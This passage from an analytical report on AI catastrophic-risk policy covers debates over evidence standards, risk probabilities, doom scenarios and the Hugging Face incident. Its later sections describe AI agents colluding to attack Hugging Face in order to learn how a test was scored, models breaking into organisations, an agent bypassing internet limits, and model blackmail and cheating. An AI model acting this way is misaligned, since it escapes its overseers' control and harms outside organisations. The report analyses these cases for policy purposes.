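The first condition, that there be a possible path to harm, seems fair. The second, that the risk can be tested for, is more worrying, because a danger doesn't become smaller when nobody knows how to test for it. The three categories that qualified were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put several others, such as models that copy themselves or undermine their safeguards, in a separate group for research, so a risk that failed a condition was not necessarily ignored.

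### Why institutions like a list

Legislators have good reasons to name particular harms. A company told to "prevent catastrophes" can't tell whether it has complied, and a court can't easily tell either. If the company must instead find out whether its model gives expert help with biological weapons, it can run tests, publish the results and let outsiders repeat them. Naming the harm also helps in choosing a safeguard, since filters on questions about viruses would do little against a model that evades control.

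A list also protects people from officials who would misuse their power. If a regulator could ban any product because it might cause some unspecified disaster, it could ban the products of a company it disliked, or protect a company it favoured, and nobody could prove it wrong. The judges in the cyanide case had a similar concern when they refused to make employers pay for every danger that science had yet to discover.

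If a law lists the harms it covers, a harm missing from the list may go unregulated, and companies have a reason to concentrate on the harms that regulators will check. Some duties avoid this problem because they don't depend on a scenario. The Federal Aviation Administration required emergency lights without defining likely evacuations, and SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Officials can learn from an incident report about a danger that nobody had thought to define. Reporting works only for dangers that give some warning, but it costs little and gives officials no power to ban anything.

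### How much evidence should come first?

Researchers disagree about how much evidence of harm governments should have before they regulate AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because the available evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. Companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and unprecedented harms have no record. They compare calls to wait for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled.

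They propose fifteen goals for rules that would produce evidence, rather than concluding that governments should regulate on a hunch. The goals include registering powerful models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., Science, 2025) puts more emphasis on grounding policy in scientific understanding rather than hype. But it also recommends policies to produce evidence faster, through testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for independent researchers. The two papers recommend many of the same first steps. They differ mostly on what governments should do while that evidence is being gathered, and on whether calls for more evidence are more often sincere or a way to delay.

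The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma." Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless or harmful, but the technology may cause harm before strong evidence is available. The report adds that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. Both reassuring and alarming test results are therefore weaker evidence.

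The dilemma is less severe if cheap measures require less evidence than expensive ones, as in the earlier payoff example. A plausible path to serious harm seems enough to justify requiring incident reports, which might supply some of the stronger evidence needed to ban a type of model. This doesn't help with a danger that cheap measures can't reduce and that gives no warning. A government then has to choose between taking an expensive precaution and accepting an unmeasured risk, and further research may not settle the question in time.

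## How has the demand been argued over catastrophic risk from AI?

A government weighing an expensive precaution against an unmeasured risk from AI would want the risk measured. Since 2023, sceptics have asked people who warn of an AI catastrophe for a mathematical model, a probability they can justify, and predictions that could turn out wrong. Some of those giving the warnings have tried to provide these, while others have replied that none of them is needed to expect trouble.

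### Cowen asks for a model

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2023), for a refereed paper in a leading journal with a formal model showing that the risk from artificial general intelligence is fairly high. He argued that if the chance of catastrophe were 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics. He had asked many well-informed people and none could name such a paper. He had looked at Carlsmith's chain of six premises and didn't think it came close.

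In a podcast quoted in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, Cowen compared AI risk with COVID and climate change. He said that people worried about either of those could point to models, and that others could argue about the models' assumptions and test them against data.

Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, conceded that researchers had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers, but he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to establish power-seeking by AI systems as a credible scientific hypothesis. He thought most people who found it credible would want to investigate it further, whether they put the chance at 10% or 90%. That seems right about research, which takes few resources, but it doesn't extend to every decision. In the earlier example of a country choosing whether to adopt a technology,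 a 10% risk justified a safeguard and a 90% risk justified giving the technology up.

An epidemic model is convincing because people can measure how fast an infection spreads and compare the model's output with next month's cases. Nobody can yet measure how often machines more capable than humans turn against people, so the output of a model of that would mostly reflect its author's assumptions. One reader built a simple model in which AI systems become better behaved at first, then rapidly worse once they can deceive people faster than people can check them. The reader reported that Cowen agreed it was cool but wasn't evidence. Another reader thought any mathematical model at this stage would be a pretence of knowledge.

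A model without data can still help people see where they disagree, as Carlsmith's premises do. Cowen also asked young readers what they would infer from the lack of refereed models, though he allowed that the claims of extreme risk might be true anyway. Readers can infer something from the lack of papers about how the people issuing the warnings work, but much less about the danger. In February 1954, for example, nobody had a model in which lithium-7 made the Castle Bravo bomb far more powerful than intended, yet that happened when it was tested the next month.

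### Does not knowing make it safe?

Cowen (2023) also argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI now. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely and human extinction is one distant possibility among many. He added that destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that keeps working, so people who spend a long time imagining the future from scratch tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

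The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accusing Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. In his example, astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, or they might want to buy uranium. Someone could list a hundred possibilities, of which "the aliens kill everyone" is only one, and conclude that the chance of death is 1%.

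Alexander objected that the items on the list are neither equally specific nor equally likely. This is the disjunction problem in another form. A pessimist using the same method could list 99 different ways for the aliens to kill everyone alongside the 99 harmless possibilities and put the risk at 50%.

Past cases don't settle how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. A sceptic can say that none of a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming has done so, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander countered with a dozen or so occasions when a more intelligent human species arose and, by his account, wiped out the one before, which suggests a risk near 100%. He argued that people have to justify choosing one comparison over the other, and that Cowen hadn't.

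Alexander's own rule for total ignorance isn't any better, though. He said that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But then someone who knows nothing about AI would give a 50% chance each to extinction mainly through disease, mainly through war and mainly through famine, which adds up to 150%. So ignorance alone can't determine the probability. Alexander reached his estimate of 33% for extinction from AI by thinking about the question at length, and a reader would need to know his reasoning.

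Uncertainty should also make confident pessimists less confident. In the discussion of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI*, one commenter noted that if people really were radically uncertain, the optimists would become more pessimistic and the pessimists more optimistic. In a passage of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that appears to be his, the economist Robin Hanson (not the philosopher Hansson) similarly objects that his opponent only appeals to uncertainty, when the feared outcome also needs several other assumptions to hold.

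In his reply, Alexander mostly didn't address Cowen's best argument, which was that no one could choose for things to stay as they are. If Americans held back, Cowen expected other dangers to arrive anyway, perhaps including less trustworthy AI from China, and he thought the benefits of more intelligence might help with some of them. He also supported work on making AI safe and had funded some of it. Cowen was right to compare the risks of going ahead with the risks of waiting. But the comparison is hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism, because a person who can't say anything about the risks of going ahead also can't say that they are smaller than the risks of waiting.

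### Probabilities that nobody can justify

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different problem in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They accepted forecasting an AI catastrophe as an academic exercise but objected to governments using the results. They argued that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% does not provide one.

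Some have argued that a forecaster can't use past cases to persuade a sceptic, because human extinction by AI is unique in Knight's sense and has no group of similar events to count. Astronomers can count thousands of small asteroid impacts and use physics to estimate how often large ones occur, but no comparable theory connects today's AI systems to a future loss of control. Forecasters are therefore left with personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

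Gaps of this size can change a decision. The country in the payoff example would skip the safeguard at 0.38% and add it at 3%.

Narayanan and Kapoor used a thought experiment to show why it is so hard to settle the matter by trusting whoever has the better forecasting record. One forecaster always knows and reports the true probability of an event. Another knows it too but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Their answers differ only for events below 1%, and each of those overestimates worsens the second forecaster's score very little. If the two forecast different sets of events, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for a 95% chance that the first scores better on a common scoring rule, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

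Those figures are so high partly because luck on the everyday questions obscures the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the *same* questions, most of that luck would cancel, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Nobody answers that many, so a good record on elections is still weak evidence about whether someone's 1% should have been one in a million.

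Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. They opposed restricting AI development because they thought restrictions would probably increase the danger. A reader asked how they could be so sure of this, given how little anyone can predict, and whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

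The reader had a point, because a rule that a policy must help even when the risk is negligible would exclude the safeguard in the payoff example, which costs 5 and achieves nothing if there is no risk. The rule would exclude it even if the true risk were 30%. Seat belts would fail too, because they don't help if there are no crashes. Some measures would pass, such as faster vaccine production, which would help against natural epidemics. But a government that adopts only those measures is in effect estimating the extra danger from AI as zero, and that estimate should have to be justified too.

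Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defended the use of such numbers in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that assigning probabilities to rare and unique events is useful in general and can inform policy. One advantage is that a stated number exposes its author to criticism. A minister who leaves out a safeguard because "the risk is speculative" is also relying on a low probability, but without stating it.

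Narayanan and Kapoor went on to say more about what they would do instead. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they left probabilities unquantified and recommended that governments work to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the ability of society to withstand harm. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, their newsletter, set out when a government intervention is extraordinary:

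- It restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm.
- It restricts people other than those who do the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It avoids the normal process of making policy, for instance through emergency powers.

They accept that precaution is sometimes right, but think a measure needs stronger reasons the more of these features it has. They also think that trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is a brittle strategy, whereas resilience spreads protection across many safeguards. Makers of nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but rivals can match a leading AI model within months.

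In this report's terms, resilience is a general safeguard, because a hospital with secure computers is safer whichever AI model an attacker uses. The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor reject the probabilities altogether, but they are willing to spend money on this kind of protection without a probability to justify it. They object to expensive restrictions. Resilience would help less if AI systems became much more capable than the people defending against them, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't share their opponents' expectations about that.

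### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Other critics have asked for evidence from existing systems. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu did so in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the debate.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that current training methods produce machines with strange preferences that nobody chose, and that once these machines are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and his co-authors asked for a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems. They said it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables, and one of its three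 parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable.

The book's online appendix lists real cases of misbehaviour, including a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans also blackmail and cheat, so these cases are poor evidence of *alien* motives. They add that such cases are rare, since millions of people use AI systems every day and hardly ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares don't find this reassuring, because companies train their models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning could explain away any good behaviour, and compare it to suspecting a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits of planning to poison the office.

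Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety the more often a dangerous system would also behave well. Suppose a system that will later turn dangerous fails a certain test 2% of the time, and a safe one fails it 0.1% of the time. One failure multiplies the odds of danger by 20, while one pass cuts them by only about 2%. So it can be reasonable to be alarmed by a failure and barely comforted by a pass. But a pass must still count for something, and a hundred independent passes would cut the odds to about a seventh of their starting value.

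The hundred passes may not be independent. If training has taught a model to look friendly whenever it might be observed, all the passes share a cause, like the generators that shared a fuel tank, and the hundredth adds little evidence to the first. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly make this objection, but they then need to say which observations would count against their theory. Barnett and colleagues complain that the two have instead fitted it to each new kind of AI after it appeared.

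A commenter on the essay replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers provoke it in a laboratory, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another pointed out that the word "alien" isn't essential, because a single human with superhuman abilities and ordinary selfish preferences might be a disaster for everyone else.

The deeper disagreement is about whether people will be able to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI can overpower humanity and a time after, and they say that methods tested only in the first period must work on the first attempt in the second. Barnett and colleagues expect a long stage in between, in which engineers can notice problems and fix them. They compare AI systems at that stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world.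 Who is right depends on how quickly AI improves and whether its early failures are visible.

### Losing to a chess engine

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people can foresee an outcome without foreseeing how it will happen. An amateur who plays Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can predict that he will lose even though he can't predict its moves. If he could predict its moves, he would be as good as Stockfish.

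This is a good answer to anyone who demands the actual path. The prediction of defeat doesn't come from listing all the ways to be checkmated and adding up their probabilities, any more than the road death total comes from listing crashes. It comes from a record. Chess players have ratings, based on their past results, and if one player's rating is $d$ points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

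$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

With a gap of 800 points this is about 99%. The formula contains nothing about openings or endgames.

There is no such record for conflicts between humanity and a more capable machine, because none has happened yet, so nobody can work out $d$. There is evidence that machines can overtake humans at particular tasks, but higher scores on many tasks don't provide a rating for the ability to take over the world.

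A chess engine also has a fixed goal, which is to beat its opponent. The analogy therefore assumes that AI systems will have goals that conflict with human survival, which Barnett and colleagues dispute. The failure scenarios all depend on such a conflict, so someone who doubts it will arise can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about chess and still think the danger is small.

Finally, both sides in chess start with the same pieces, but in a real conflict the weaker thinker might start with far more resources, such as factories and power stations. Even a poor player can beat Stockfish if Stockfish starts with too few pieces. Chess also has fixed rules, while the real world allows moves that nobody has thought of, which probably favours the better thinker. So the analogy shows that a vague warning can be reasonable, but not how likely it is to be true.

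### Testing the routes to extinction

Researchers at RAND responded to the demand for a possible path by looking for one. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked what it would take for nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate damage to the climate to kill everyone.

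Extinction is an extremely high standard, since a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. The researchers thought that even a war using every nuclear weapon would probably not cause extinction. They couldn't rule out the other two routes, although either would take an enormous effort over a long time. They found no scenario in which extinction was certain.

They also said that an AI system would have to gain control of important physical systems, keep itself running without human maintenance, and persuade or deceive people so that they didn't stop it. These abilities look like prerequisites shared by the different routes, so they are more useful to officials than the routes themselves. Officials can watch for a machine that no longer needs maintenance workers without knowing what it would do next. The researchers also listed the *aim* of causing extinction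 as a requirement. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that it is one, because in their account people die as a side effect.

Examining one route to extinction at a time can miss combinations of routes, as well as any route that nobody listed. Two disasters that each leave scattered survivors might together leave none, or too few to recover. A government would also have enough reason to act on a risk that is unlikely and falls short of extinction, such as a 1% chance of losing half the population.

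### A story that people can score

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, goes to the other extreme and describes the near future almost month by month. In it, a fictional company builds a series of AI agents, each of which helps to build the next, until one secretly arranges for its successor to be even less loyal to humans. At the time of publication, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the most powerful systems to arrive, though their median estimates were later.

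The story was detailed enough to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), written by the same team, compared the story's account of 2025 with what had happened. It found that progress on the quantitative predictions was running at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. For example, the team had expected coding agents to score 85% on a well-known test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best reported scores were about 75%.

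A wrong detail like this doesn't refute the general claim, because even an excellent forecast with this many details will almost certainly contain mistakes. Readers should still get some account of which mistakes would matter. Slower progress, for example, moves the dates back but gives very little evidence about whether the agents in the story would betray anyone.

The next few years may provide little of that evidence anyway. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) records that authors from the two camps largely agree about what AI will do before strong artificial general intelligence arrives. If both camps expect the same events for several years, scoring their forecasts over those years can't show which is right about what follows.

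### When a safeguard makes something else worse

In July 2026, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published a broader set of scenarios in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory). He sorted the possible disasters into five families that can overlap. In the first four, people misuse AI to cause a catastrophe, AI escapes human control, a few people use AI to take power, or AI shifts the global balance of power towards authoritarian countries. In the fifth, which he called a "hot mess", many smaller problems combine and no single cause is to blame.

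Barak found *AI 2027* much more realistic than the story of Sable because it depends less on a sudden leap in ability and more on a chain of systems inside believable institutions. His reason concerns how the disaster comes about, so he doesn't seem to have been swayed by extra detail, which can make a story seem more likely than it is.

He separated the families mainly because a precaution against one can make another worse. Keeping the best models away from the public might stop a terrorist from using them, but it would also leave them with a few companies and officials, which is what someone afraid of a seizure of power wants to avoid. Suppose misuse and a seizure of power each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster and never happen together. If restricting access halves the first risk and doubles the second, the total rises from 4% to 5%. If misuse has a 4% chance and a seizure of power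 1%, the same restriction lowers the total from 5% to 4%.

The seat belt argument is seriously limited when a measure helps on some failure paths and does harm on others. The total risk isn't enough to decide whether to adopt such a measure, so a warning that "AI could go terribly wrong" gives no reason to restrict access or to widen it. To choose, people need at least a rough idea of which dangers are larger. They still don't need any one path to be *likely*, since no danger in the example exceeds 4%.

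Barak thinks some measures would help in most of his scenarios, including research on controlling AI, better monitoring of orders for synthetic DNA, and giving strong AI tools to the bodies that oversee governments. He wants restrictions kept narrow and aimed at specific, measurable risks. But he guesses that if AI does turn out badly, it will be through the hot mess, a kind of disaster he says is unpredictable by nature. He compares it to the First World War, which had deep causes and a trigger but which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict. A government that acted only on measurable risks would therefore do little to prevent the bad outcome he considers most likely.

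### What happened in the summer of 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their systems had acted outside their limits. The largest was a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traced the attack to a large group of the company's own agents, which were supposed to be taking a security test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

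Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported in July. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot.

California's SB 53 and the European code of practice, both written before these events, mention cyberattacks and loss of control, the general kind of failure that occurred. Neither of the well-known stories described the exact path the failure took. Sable escapes to pursue its own goals, and the disloyal agent in *AI 2027* corrupts its successor, but neither breaks into another company to learn how an exam is marked.

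Someone who had insisted on being told the actual path beforehand would therefore have rejected a warning that turned out to be right about the kind of failure. But "AI does something unauthorised on a computer network" is a broad category, and predicting it correctly is much less impressive than predicting a narrow one. Barak's sample scenario also mentions internal models acting in the outside world without authority, but he published it in the same month as the first disclosures, so it isn't a good test of foresight.

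The summer's events did little to weaken any of the rival theories. Barnett and colleagues had said the most plausible risks were those with precedents, such as systems that exploit the way people score them, and the agents' apparent motive at Hugging Face was similar. That motive also fits Barak's view that today's models fail in ways connected to the task they were given and don't secretly pursue some unrelated plan. The communication between agents is harder to reconcile with his hope of using AI systems to monitor each other, which works only if they don't cooperate against the people in charge. The agents in the attack were not each other's monitors, however, so this isn't a direct test. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that hundreds of agents cooperated in something their developer had not authorised.

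These cases make it hard to maintain that AI agents will stay where people put them. They don't show that a catastrophe is likely, because many steps separate a break-in at a software company from the permanent loss of human control, and nobody knows how many of those steps would follow. The companies discovered the attacks and nobody is known to have died, but this doesn't show that a catastrophe is unlikely.

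The incidents were more informative about test design. In Anthropic's case, a single mistake in setting up a test meant that a model could reach real organisations. The FAA's rule on single failures would have required a second barrier. To apply that rule, testers would have needed to identify only one possible path from the model to the open internet, and would not have needed to explain why a model might take it.
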